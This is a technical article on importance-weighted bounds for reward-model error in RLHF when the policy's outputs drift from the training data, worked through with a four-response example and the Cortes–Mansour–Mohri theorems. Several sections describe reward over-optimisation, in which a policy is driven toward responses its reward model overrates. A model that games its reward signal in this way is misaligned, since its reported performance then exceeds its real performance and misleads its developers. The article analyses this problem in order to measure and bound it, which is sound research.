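# Importance-weighted generalisation bounds for reward models under policy-induced distribution shift

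## The reward model, its training data and the policy's outputs

An importance-weighted generalisation bound is an inequality that caps a reward model's error on text from one language model when its training data came from another. Such bounds are needed in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models respond in ways that people prefer. Asking people about every response generated during training would cost too much, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, and train the language model to produce responses that it scores highly. This training changes the language model's responses, so a reward model that was accurate on earlier responses may be badly wrong on new ones.

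### From choices to scores

A policy π assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. In RLHF the policy is a language model. Developers usually begin with a model trained to imitate example answers (the supervised fine-tuned model), which serves as the reference policy π₀. It generates two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Each entry in the preference data consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l.

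Choices are not yet scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has an unknown numerical score, the true reward r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give an even split. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model, r̂, by minimising the logistic loss, which is the average over the data of

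−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

A reward model that scores the winner one unit above the loser has a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that scores it one unit below has a loss of 1.31. The formula is an assumption about people and may be false. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, uses the phrase "correctly specified" only for the case in which the assumption holds.

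In the last step, the developers train a new policy π to raise the average r̂ score of its own responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from π₀.

The training distribution over prompts and responses, Q, describes the preference data, with prompts drawn from the labelling set and responses from π₀. The policy distribution, P, describes the new policy's outputs, with prompts drawn from the set on which that policy works and responses from π. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write each as a product of a prompt distribution and a policy, so P can differ from Q through the prompts, the responses or both. They also allow π₀ to stand for a mixture of several earlier policies, which is closer to how developers collect preference data.

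### Four responses to one prompt

To illustrate the difference, suppose there is one prompt with four possible responses, and the reward model overestimates all four, the last one badly.

| Response | Probability under Q | Probability under P | Overestimate, r̂ − r | Contribution to average under Q | Contribution to average under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
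| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.240 |
| Average error | | | | 0.039 | 0.282 |

The reward model is the same function in both cases, but its average error is about seven times as large under P. Almost all of the increase comes from a response that the reference policy produces once in a hundred attempts.

### Why a held-out test says little

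The usual check on a fitted model is to measure its error on held-out data. For a reward model, this means further samples from Q, so the test estimates the error under Q, which is 0.039. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about the 0.282. A small test set can also mislead by understating the error under Q. With 100 responses from Q, the chance that the fourth response never appears is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and in that case the expected average error is 0.033, slightly below the true 0.039.

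Public benchmarks have the same weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on prompts from the policy's training set, so accuracy on a benchmark of other prompts and other models' responses may be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It compared several measures of reward-model accuracy by how well each predicted the policy's eventual improvement. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 was a substantially worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set, and it correlated negatively with improvement. This result mostly concerns the prompts, and the shift in responses is an additional problem.

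A hospital that trains a diagnostic classifier on images from one scanner and then buys another also faces distribution shift, but the change of scanner is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The new images might as easily fall where the classifier is good as where it is bad. In RLHF, the reward model itself determines which responses become common. A response gains probability when r̂ is high, and r̂ can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimisation raises the probability of both kinds of response, while responses that the reward model underrates become rare, so there is little reason to expect overestimates and underestimates to cancel under P. In the example, the response with the largest overestimate is also the one whose probability rises from 1% to 40%.

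Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalise this argument in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. They prove that, under three conditions, a small step that raises the policy's regularised reward also raises a second objective, which is the reward model's training loss on the policy's samples minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Informally, the conditions are that policy optimisation exposes the reward model's errors, that the loss responds to those errors, and that the penalty does not outweigh the effect. The result depends mostly on the first condition, which is close to what one would want to prove. The lemma is therefore best read as a statement of when optimisation leads the policy towards the reward model's errors, and whether this happens in a given training run is an empirical question.

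### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, further optimisation against the learned reward lowers the true one. The best-known evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they fitted smaller proxy reward models to its choices. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

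"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the initial one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. When the policy draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows d(α − β log d).

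If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on the proxy would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell instead, so such noise cannot fully explain the result. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that the samples move out of the reward model's training distribution. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the cause experimentally.

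More preference data would help, though perhaps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent normal variables. In this model, the gain over the reference policy is at most √(2 log(1 + 2pn)) standard deviations, where n is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. When p = 1, increasing n from 30,000 to 300,000 raises this bound from 4.7 to 5.2. A law of this form closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

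*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines more directly how a reward model behaves as the policy changes. Every 300 steps of policy training, the current policy answered 2,000 unseen instructions. The proxy and a gold model of 7 billion parameters both scored the answers, and the paper reports the discrepancy between the two score distributions. The discrepancy shrank early in training, then grew as the policy moved far from its starting point. It grew fastest in the first round, when the reward model had been trained only on the reference policy's responses. The average gold score in that round turned negative past a KL divergence of about 200, but it stayed positive in later rounds, when reward models had been refitted to comparisons of newer policies' responses. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), and the measure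 compares score distributions, so it does not count how many pairs of responses the proxy misordered.

The decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 samples in a run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short and questions with an answer key are a favourable case, but the result is a reason not to treat the four-response example as typical. How far the error grows depends on the reward model and the policy, so it would help to have a bound that takes both as inputs.

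### What has to stay the same

Data from Q can give a bound that holds under P only if the two distributions have something in common. The usual assumption is covariate shift, meaning that the inputs occur with different frequencies under Q and P but the rule that labels them stays the same. For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the labelling rule is the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) interprets over-optimisation as covariate shift.

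The assumption is fairly mild for a fixed group of labellers with fixed instructions. It fails if the developers rewrite the labelling guidelines between collecting the data and judging the new policy, or if they recruit a different mix of people, since each label reflects the preferences of the person who gave it. It could also fail less noticeably if the new policy's responses are so long that labellers begin to skim. In all these cases, the old labels no longer reflect how labellers would judge the new policy's responses, and the reweighting used in importance-weighted bounds does not correct this.

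The covariate shift assumption can also hold when the labels do not measure the right thing. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose responses that only appear to match their intent. If a persuasive wrong answer wins comparisons under Q and would also win them under P, the labelling rule has not changed and the assumption holds. The true reward r is the score behind the labellers' choices, so a bound on the distance between r̂ and r does not limit how far r is from what the labellers would want on reflection.

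### Three things a bound can be about

"The reward model's error under P" can mean any of three quantities, and a bound on one does not necessarily bound the others.

The preference loss under P is the average logistic loss on pairs of responses that the new policy generates. It is the easiest to connect with data, because labellers produce exactly the choices it needs, but it is rather insensitive to errors in the reward model. Suppose that responses 1 and 4 in the example have equal true rewards. Labellers would split evenly between them, while the reward model, which exaggerates the difference by 0.58, would predict that response 4 wins 64% of the time. The expected loss on that pair would be 0.735, only slightly above the minimum of 0.693. Only about 2% of pairs under Q contain response 4 and a different response, compared with 48% under P.

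The squared reward error under P is the average of (r̂ − r)² over the new policy's responses. In the example it is 0.148, which is 28 times the 0.0053 under Q. Squaring gives the fourth response still more influence. However, nobody observes r. Tang and colleagues define the squared error under Q and build their bound on it, but they acknowledge that pairwise labels do not usually reveal this error.

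The gap in average reward is the difference between the average score that the reward model assigns to the new policy and the average true reward that the policy earns. By linearity it is the mean error:

E_P[r̂] − E_P[r] = E_P[r̂ − r],

which is 0.282 in the example. This is the quantity of most practical interest, since it measures how far the reported performance of the policy exceeds its real performance. Its size can never exceed the square root of the squared error (here 0.384), so a bound on the squared error yields a bound on the gap. The converse fails, because large errors of opposite sign can average to nothing.

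The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and the preference data cannot determine the constant. The constant affects the squared error and the gap but not the preference loss, so researchers have to fix it by convention. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy had an average reward of zero, while Tang and colleagues take both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The convention matters less when comparing two policies on the same prompts, because the constant cancels. In the example, the reward model overestimates the improvement from the reference policy to the new one by 0.282 − 0.039 = 0.243, whatever constant one adds to its scores.

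## Estimating the error for one fixed policy

Developers can measure the 0.282 in the four-response example directly by collecting labels on the new policy's responses. They can also estimate it from the old labels if they can work out, for each labelled response, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. They then weight each labelled response by that ratio.

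### The reweighting identity

Let L(x, y) be the reward model's loss on a prompt and response, for whichever kind of error is of interest, and let the weight w(x, y) be P(x, y) / Q(x, y). The average under Q of the weight times the loss is

E_Q[wL] = Σ Q(x, y) · [P(x, y) / Q(x, y)] · L(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) L(x, y) = E_P[L],

because Q cancels. The left side is an average over the training distribution, from which the developers have samples, and the right side is the error they want. In the example, with the overestimate r̂ − r as the loss, the calculation runs as follows.

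| Response | Probability under Q | Weight w | Loss L | wL | Contribution to average under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.240 |
| Average | | | | | 0.282 |

With n labelled responses from Q, the estimate is

L̂_w = (1/n) Σ w(x_i, y_i) L(x_i, y_i),

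and its expected value is exactly E_P[L] for any n. Statisticians have long used the same device in simulation, under the name importance sampling. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, brought it to covariate shift, as a way of fitting models to data whose inputs come from the wrong distribution.

An estimate can be right on average but badly wrong in most samples. The estimate is about 0.04 in the 37% of 100-response samples that miss response 4, about 0.28 in the 37% that contain it once, and about 0.52 in the 18% that contain it twice. A useful bound has to limit how much the estimate varies between samples.

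The identity also has two conditions. First, Q must give positive probability to every input to which P does. If the reference policy never produced response 4, the sum on the left would lose its last term and come to 0.042. We could not detect the omission from the losses, but we could from the weights, which average exactly 1 under Q when the condition holds and would average only 0.6 here. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly weaker condition, which lets Q give zero probability to inputs where the quantity being averaged is zero. This helps little with a reward model, because nobody knows in advance where it makes no error.

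Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet the support condition automatically. Their last step, the softmax function, gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a positive probability, so every response has a positive probability too. This holds only if the developers sampled from the full distribution, and many sampling schemes discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, which gives some responses zero probability under Q. Even with full sampling, a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under Q meets the condition but will almost certainly never appear in a dataset.

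The second condition is covariate shift, which means that the probability of a label given an input is the same under both distributions. The loss depends on both the input and the label, so the weight should be a ratio of their joint probabilities. Each joint probability is the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input. Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, and the weight depends on the input alone. Otherwise the weight also includes a ratio of label probabilities, which developers can rarely determine.

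### Prompts, responses and pairs

A prompt and response have probability ρ(x)π(y | x), where ρ is the distribution of prompts. When the labelling set and the new policy's prompts come from the same ρ, it cancels, and the weight of a single response is

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

The two responses in a preference pair are independent draws from the policy. As Ackermann and colleagues show, the prompt and label probabilities cancel here as well, and the weight of a pair is the product of two response ratios:

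w(x, y_w, y_l) = [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)].

Developers can calculate these ratios by running both language models over the stored response, multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to its successive tokens, and dividing one product by the other. In most work on covariate shift, obtaining the ratio is the main difficulty. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) call the case of a known ratio "unrealistic" in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, and *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a commentary on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, remarks that estimating the ratio is as hard as estimating a probability density. RLHF is an exception because developers own the models that define both distributions over responses. They can't calculate the ratios when they buy or download preference data and have no access to the models that wrote the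 responses.

Prompts are harder to weight because nobody has a formula for ρ. If the two prompt distributions differ, the weight gains a factor ρ_P(x) / ρ_Q(x). Vogel and colleagues treat a manageable case, in which only the shares of groups within the population change. If coding prompts make up 10% of the labelling set and 40% of the new policy's work, and the distribution within the coding and non-coding groups stays the same, then every coding prompt has a factor of 4 and every other prompt a factor of 0.67. Vogel and colleagues' bound accounts for having to estimate the training shares from the data, and it grows without limit as the smallest of those shares approaches zero.

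Products of ratios grow quickly. In the example, the weight of a pair ranges from 0.02, for two copies of response 1, to 1,600, for two copies of response 4. Comparing a response with itself is useless for learning preferences, but with realistic prompts two different responses can both have large weights. Token probabilities also multiply, so if a policy makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely, the weight of the response is about 14,000, far more than the 40 for response 4 in the example.

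### Measuring the size of the weights

The bounds use two summaries of the weights. The maximum weight M is the largest value that w takes, which is 40 in the example. The second moment d2 is the average of w² under Q:

d2 = E_Q[w²] = 0.70 · 0.14² + 0.20 · 1² + 0.09 · 3.3² + 0.01 · 40² ≈ 17.2.

Response 4 alone contributes 16 of this. Since the weights average 1, their variance is d2 − 1.

Both summaries belong to a family of measures called Rényi divergences. For an order α other than 1, the divergence of P from Q is

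D_α(P‖Q) = (1 / (α − 1)) · log E_Q[w^α],

and d_α denotes its exponential. At α = 2 this gives the second moment above. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) sets out the special cases that matter here. At order 1, defined as a limit, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the maximum weight. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (P − Q)² / Q is the chi-squared divergence, an older measure of the distance between two distributions. Hence d2 = 1 + χ².

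Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. In the example it is 1.64 at order 1, 2.85 at order 2 and 3.69 at infinite order. Taking exponentials gives

e^KL ≤ d2 ≤ M,

or 5.2 ≤ 17.2 ≤ 40. RLHF papers usually report the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, so a reader can work out the least that d2 could be. At a KL divergence of 10 it is already 22,000. The KL divergence sets no upper limit on d2, however. Suppose that a policy gives probability 0.01 to a response that had probability 10⁻¹² under Q. That response adds only 0.23 to the KL divergence but 100 million to d2.

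Rényi divergences add for independent draws (*Rényi Divergence and Majorization*, 2010), so their exponentials multiply. For pairs of responses to the single prompt in the example, M becomes 40² = 1,600 and d2 becomes 17.2² ≈ 296. With many prompts, each prompt's second moment is squared before averaging, so an uneven shift raises the average for pairs above the square of the single-response average. If half the prompts have a second moment of 1 and the other half 33.4, the average is still 17.2 for single responses but about 559 for pairs.

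A language model has too many possible responses to sum w² over all of them. But d2 also equals E_P[w], the average weight of the new policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling from the new policy, without labels. The estimate can be poor because the sample may miss responses with enormous weights. Sampling is even less useful for M, since the largest weight in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest weight overall.

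### Two bounds for one policy

In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) derive bounds from these quantities. They assume that the weights are known, that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and, for their first results, that M is finite. The commentary on the blog Three-Toed Sloth calls that last assumption "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless", because the weights are unbounded even for two bell curves with the same width and slightly different centres. A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so its M is finite, though it may be far too large to be useful.

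Their Proposition 1 applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded values strays from its expected value. Each term wL lies between 0 and M, so the inequality gives

Pr(|L̂_w − E_P[L]| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / M²).

Setting the right side equal to δ, the chance of failure that one is prepared to accept, and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

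|L̂_w − E_P[L]| ≤ M √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose the developers have 10,000 responses from the reference policy and know the true reward of each, as in experiments where a gold model supplies the scores. With δ = 0.05, the width is 40 × 0.0136 = 0.54. An estimate of 0.282 would then guarantee only that the true error is below 0.83, when the maximum possible error is 1.

The range of wL is a crude guide to how much it varies. A variable between 0 and 40 can have a variance as high as 400, which happens when it is at each end half the time. In the example, wL is near zero 99% of the time and its variance is 5.7. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its bound must hold for a variance of 400 even when the actual variance is 5.7.

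A better bound therefore needs a limit on the variance, and Lemma 2 of Cortes and colleagues supplies one. In its simplest form the argument takes one line: since L is at most 1, w²L² is at most w², and so

E_Q[w²L²] ≤ E_Q[w²] = d2.

In the example the left side is 5.8 and the right side 17.2. The general form, which follows from Hölder's inequality, is

E_Q[w²L²] ≤ d_{α+1} · E_P[L]^(1 − 1/α)

for any α of at least 1, with the simple form at α = 1. As α grows, the right side approaches M · E_P[L], which can be much smaller than d2 when the reward model is accurate under P.

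Theorem 1 combines the lemma with Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes account of variance. Let σ² be the variance of wL. Since wL never differs from its mean by more than M, Bernstein's inequality gives

Pr(E_P[L] − L̂_w > ε) ≤ exp(−(nε²/2) / (σ² + εM/3)).

Setting this equal to δ produces a quadratic equation in ε. Cortes and colleagues solve it, simplify the root and replace σ² with d2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

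E_P[L] ≤ L̂_w + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · d2 · log(1/δ) / n).

For the same 10,000 responses, the two added terms are 0.008 and 0.102, for a total of 0.11, so an estimate of 0.282 now guarantees an error below 0.39. The bound is tighter mainly because M multiplies 1/n here instead of 1/√n as in Proposition 1, so the term containing it soon becomes negligible. The term that shrinks slowly contains √d2, which is about 4.1, instead of M, which is 40. A little of the improvement arises because Theorem 1 limits the error only from above, while Proposition 1 limits it on both sides. A one-sided version of Proposition 1 has a width of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for Theorem 1.

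The next table gives the widths from Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 at δ = 0.05 for several sample sizes. For pairs, the loss can be either the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order or the logistic loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the logistic loss on a pair lies between 0.31 and 1.31, and subtracting 0.31 brings it into the required range.

| Sample size | Proposition 1, single responses | Theorem 1, single responses | Proposition 1, pairs | Theorem 1, pairs |
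|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 217 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 69 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 22 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.033 | 6.9 | 0.17 |

A width above 1 is uninformative, since the loss cannot exceed 1. About 200,000 pairs are needed to match the width that Theorem 1 gives for 10,000 single responses. This is because the variance of the weighted estimate is at most d2/n, so the data are roughly equivalent to n/d2 responses from the new policy, which Metelli and colleagues use as the effective sample size. It is about 580 for 10,000 single responses and about 34 for 10,000 pairs.

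When the reward model has low error under P, the general form of Lemma 2 gives a tighter bound. If the weighted estimate were zero, Theorem 1 with d2 would still allow an error of up to 0.11. Replacing d2 with M · E_P[L] puts the unknown error on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it lowers the limit to 0.04. When the estimate is 0.282, the same substitution reduces the width only from 0.110 to 0.104.

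For an upper limit on the error, the term in M is unnecessary. A heavy response can push the estimate far above the true error, but wL is never negative, so nothing can pull the estimate down in the same way. The estimate falls short only when heavy responses are scarcer than expected, and the second moment is enough to control that. For t ≥ 0, e^(−t) is at most 1 − t + t²/2, and therefore for any λ > 0

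E_Q[exp(−λwL)] ≤ exp(−λ E_P[L] + λ² d2 / 2).

Multiplying n such factors together and choosing λ = ε/d2 gives Pr(E_P[L] − L̂_w > ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2 · d2)), so the width is only the square-root term of Theorem 1. The width falls slightly for single responses, from 0.110 to 0.102, and more for 10,000 pairs, from 0.74 to 0.42.

Even then, the bound is loose. A sample of 10,000 responses contains about 100 copies of response 4, give or take 10, and each copy adds 0.0024 to the estimate, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.024. The bound's width of 0.11 is larger mainly because the bound must hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including one that equals 1 on response 4.

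### Whether the dependence on d2 is avoidable

Proposition 2 of Cortes and colleagues is a lower bound on how far the weighted estimate can miss. It assumes that M is finite, that the variance of the weights divided by M² is at least 1/n, and that the set of reward models under consideration includes one whose loss is 1 on every input. Then, with probability at least 2/41², or about 0.1%, the estimate for at least one reward model in the set misses by

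√((d2 − 1) / (4n))

or more. In the example the second condition holds once there are 99 responses. With 10,000 responses the expression equals 0.020, about a fifth of the width from Theorem 1.

The proof uses a reward model that is wrong everywhere. Its loss is always 1, so its true error is 1 and its weighted estimate is the average weight in the sample. The average weight has a standard deviation of √((d2 − 1)/n), or 0.040, and the proposition concerns estimates that miss the true error by at least half that amount. The guaranteed probability of 0.1% is very conservative, because at this sample size the average weight is close to normally distributed and misses by that much about 62% of the time.

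So the factor √(d2/n) in Theorem 1 comes from the weighted average itself, and a better proof could not remove it for every reward model. But the proposition covers only that estimator. For the reward model in the proof, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would give exactly 1, with no error.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) covers every possible estimator. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which a policy sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward, which matches a prompt, a response and a score. The paper considers the worst case over all reward functions within given limits. If the weights are not too heavy-tailed and n is large enough, the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can achieve is, up to a constant factor,

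(1/n) · E_Q[w²(σ² + R_max²)],

where σ² is now the noise in the observed rewards and R_max is the limit on their expected size. When σ² and R_max are constants, this is proportional to d2/n. Plain importance weighting achieves the same rate, so in this setting nothing can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The result depends on contexts practically never repeating. Contexts that recur with positive probability drop out of the R_max term, and the four-response example, which has a single prompt, shows why. If the loss on each response is always the same, a developer who has seen each response once can get 0.282 exactly by multiplying each loss by the response's known probability under P and adding the results. With 1,000 sampled responses, the chance of having missed response 4 is about 1 in 23,000, whereas the weighted estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.075. *On Minimax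 Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) studies the corresponding problem with finitely many actions and derives a lower bound over all estimators.

Real preference data are closer to the first setting. A dataset may contain the same prompt several times, but two long responses are almost never identical, so the loss on a new response can't be looked up in the data. Removing the dependence on d2 requires an assumption that links the loss on one response to the loss on another.

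### Why the policy has to come first

All the upper bounds above apply to one reward model and one policy, both chosen without using the data being averaged. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require the terms w(x_i, y_i) L(x_i, y_i) to be values of a fixed function on independent draws. They do not apply if the same responses were used to determine that function.

In RLHF, the loss and the weights both depend on the preference data, because developers fit the reward model r̂ to those data and then train the policy π against r̂. They therefore need a held-out sample from the reference policy that they have not used to fit r̂ or train π. They can weight this sample to bound the error under P, provided that they settle on the policy before calculating the bound.

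Metelli and colleagues note that when someone chooses P by optimising the weighted estimate, with enough freedom, the best choice puts as much probability as possible on the sampled point with the highest value, which makes the estimate unreliable. They instead optimise a lower confidence limit, which penalises a large d2, although the inequality behind that limit also assumes a fixed P. The estimate is even easier to game when it uses errors in place of rewards. A policy that never produces any of the sampled responses gives them all a weight of zero, so its estimated error is zero whatever its true error.

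Ordinary model selection can cause the same problem. A developer might have ten policies, each with a true error of 0.282 and each favouring a different response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time. The developer estimates all ten errors from the same 100 held-out responses and keeps the policy with the lowest estimate. Each favoured response has a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. The chance that at least one is missing is about 99%, so the developer will almost always choose a policy whose estimated error is near 0.04.

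## Extending the bound to a finite set of policies

The developer who picks the best-looking of ten policies needs a bound that holds for all ten at once, so that it holds for whichever one is picked. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So if Theorem 1 of Cortes and colleagues fails for each policy with probability at most 0.005, the probability that it fails for any of the ten is at most 0.05. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 5.3. With 10,000 responses, this increases the width only from 0.11 to 0.15. With the 100 responses of the example, the width is 2.8, which is too large to be informative. A large width is appropriate here, because the lowest estimate is probably near 0.04 while the true error is 0.282.

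### Covering every policy and reward model

Theorem 1 does not cover a weighted estimate computed on the same data that shaped r̂ and π, because neither the loss nor the weights are then fixed in advance. The repair is to write down, before seeing the data, a finite set Π of policies and a finite set R of reward models that between them contain everything training could produce. For any one pair on the list, the weights and the loss are fixed functions, so Theorem 1 applies. The list has |Π||R| pairs. Allowing each a failure probability of δ/(|Π||R|) keeps the total at or below δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in Π and every reward model r̂ in R satisfy

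E_P[L] ≤ L̂_w + 2M_π Λ / (3n) + √(2 · d2(π) · Λ / n),

where Λ = log|Π| + log|R| + log(1/δ), and P, M_π and d2(π) belong to the policy in question.

This inequality has no term for the training procedure and holds for whichever pair training selects, even if training steers the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most.

Suppose every policy on the list has M ≤ 40 and d2 ≤ 17.2, the values from the four-response example. The widths at δ = 0.05 are as follows.

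| Chosen with the help of the sample | Λ | Width, 10,000 responses | Width, 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| One of 1,000 policies | 9.9 | 0.21 | 0.061 |
| One of a million reward models | 16.8 | 0.29 | 0.081 |
| Both | 23.7 | 0.35 | 0.097 |

The bound for a billion candidate pairs is only about three times as wide as the bound for a single pair, because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the last row, an estimate of 0.282 from 10,000 responses guarantees a true error below 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a pair fixed in advance. Because the loss is never negative, we can drop the term in M, as we could for a single policy, which reduces the width from 0.35 to 0.29. Preference pairs have much larger weights, so a width of 0.35 requires about 240,000 of them.

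The third row is Theorem 2 of Cortes and colleagues, which adds log|H| to log(1/δ) for a finite set H of hypotheses. They consider one training distribution and one target distribution, so the hypothesis varies while the weights stay fixed. That suits most covariate shift problems, where the target population is given. In RLHF, however, training produces the target distribution. Extending the theorem to policies requires no new mathematics, because the proof of Theorem 1 depends on the weights only through M and d2.

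The union bound is loose when candidates resemble one another. Successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy during training) may differ very little, so their estimates will tend to fail on the same samples. If the candidates were a thousand identical copies of one policy, their estimates would all fail together, with the same probability as a single estimate, but the bound would still include a log 1,000 term.

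Preference data often come from several models, and importance weights can account for this. He, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, weight each response against the policy that wrote it and prove a Bernstein bound for the pooled data. M becomes the largest ratio over all the source policies, and d2 becomes an average weighted by the amount of data from each. If half of the 10,000 responses came from a newer policy with a d2 of 2, the average would be 9.6, and the width for 1,000 policies would drop from 0.21 to 0.16. However, their theorem covers one policy fixed in advance, and they use its right side as a training objective. The theorem alone doesn't certify the policy selected by that training, because a bound for that policy needs a log|Π| term or some substitute.

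### Keeping labels back for evaluation

Most of Λ in the last row of the table comes from the choice of reward model, and developers can remove that part by splitting the labelled data in two (by prompt, if some prompts have several labelled responses). They fit r̂ on the first part, train the policy against it and save 1,000 checkpoints. They use the second part only to estimate errors, so the reward model and checkpoints don't depend on it. If the second part contains 10,000 responses, the choice of checkpoint adds only log 1,000 to Λ, and the width is 0.21. If the developers commit beforehand to the last checkpoint, the width is 0.11. The size of the reward model no longer matters, because the fitted network counts as one candidate however many parameters it has.

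Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find the same reduction in a related problem. Their bound for a trained language model includes a penalty for the model's complexity, and the penalty disappears when they evaluate the model on a labelled corpus that they did not use to choose it.

The developers cannot train r̂ on the labels they hold back for evaluation, though those labels could have improved it. If they look at the estimated errors, change the reward model and train again, the new checkpoints depend on the evaluation labels, and the bound no longer covers them. A project that refits its reward model every few weeks would need fresh evaluation labels each time, or a list of candidates long enough to cover every round.

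An alternative is to collect labels on the new policy's own responses. For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality without weights then gives a width of 0.11 from about 120 labels, the same width that Theorem 1 gives from 10,000 old ones. For 1,000 checkpoints, a width of 0.21 would take about 110 new labels on each, or 110,000 in total, whereas the same 10,000 old labels can be used for every checkpoint. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) makes a similar observation about online services, where companies usually compare a few candidate systems by deploying each one and collecting new data.

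### Choosing a policy by its bound

Each policy has its own width, so the policy with the lowest estimated error may not have the lowest bound. Suppose one of the 1,000 checkpoints has an estimated error of 0.20 and the weights of the example. Another has an estimated error of 0.25 but has stayed closer to the reference policy, with M = 4 and d2 = 2. With 10,000 responses, the bound is 0.41 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so a cautious developer would prefer the second.

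Swaminathan and Joachims built a learning method on this comparison, which they call counterfactual risk minimisation. Their data are logs from services such as search engines and advertising systems. A log records what the system showed, how probable that choice was and how the user reacted, but not how the user would have reacted to anything else. They prove a bound on expected loss that holds for every policy in a class. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarises it, without constants, as

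R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + O(√(V(π) · C / n) + C / n).

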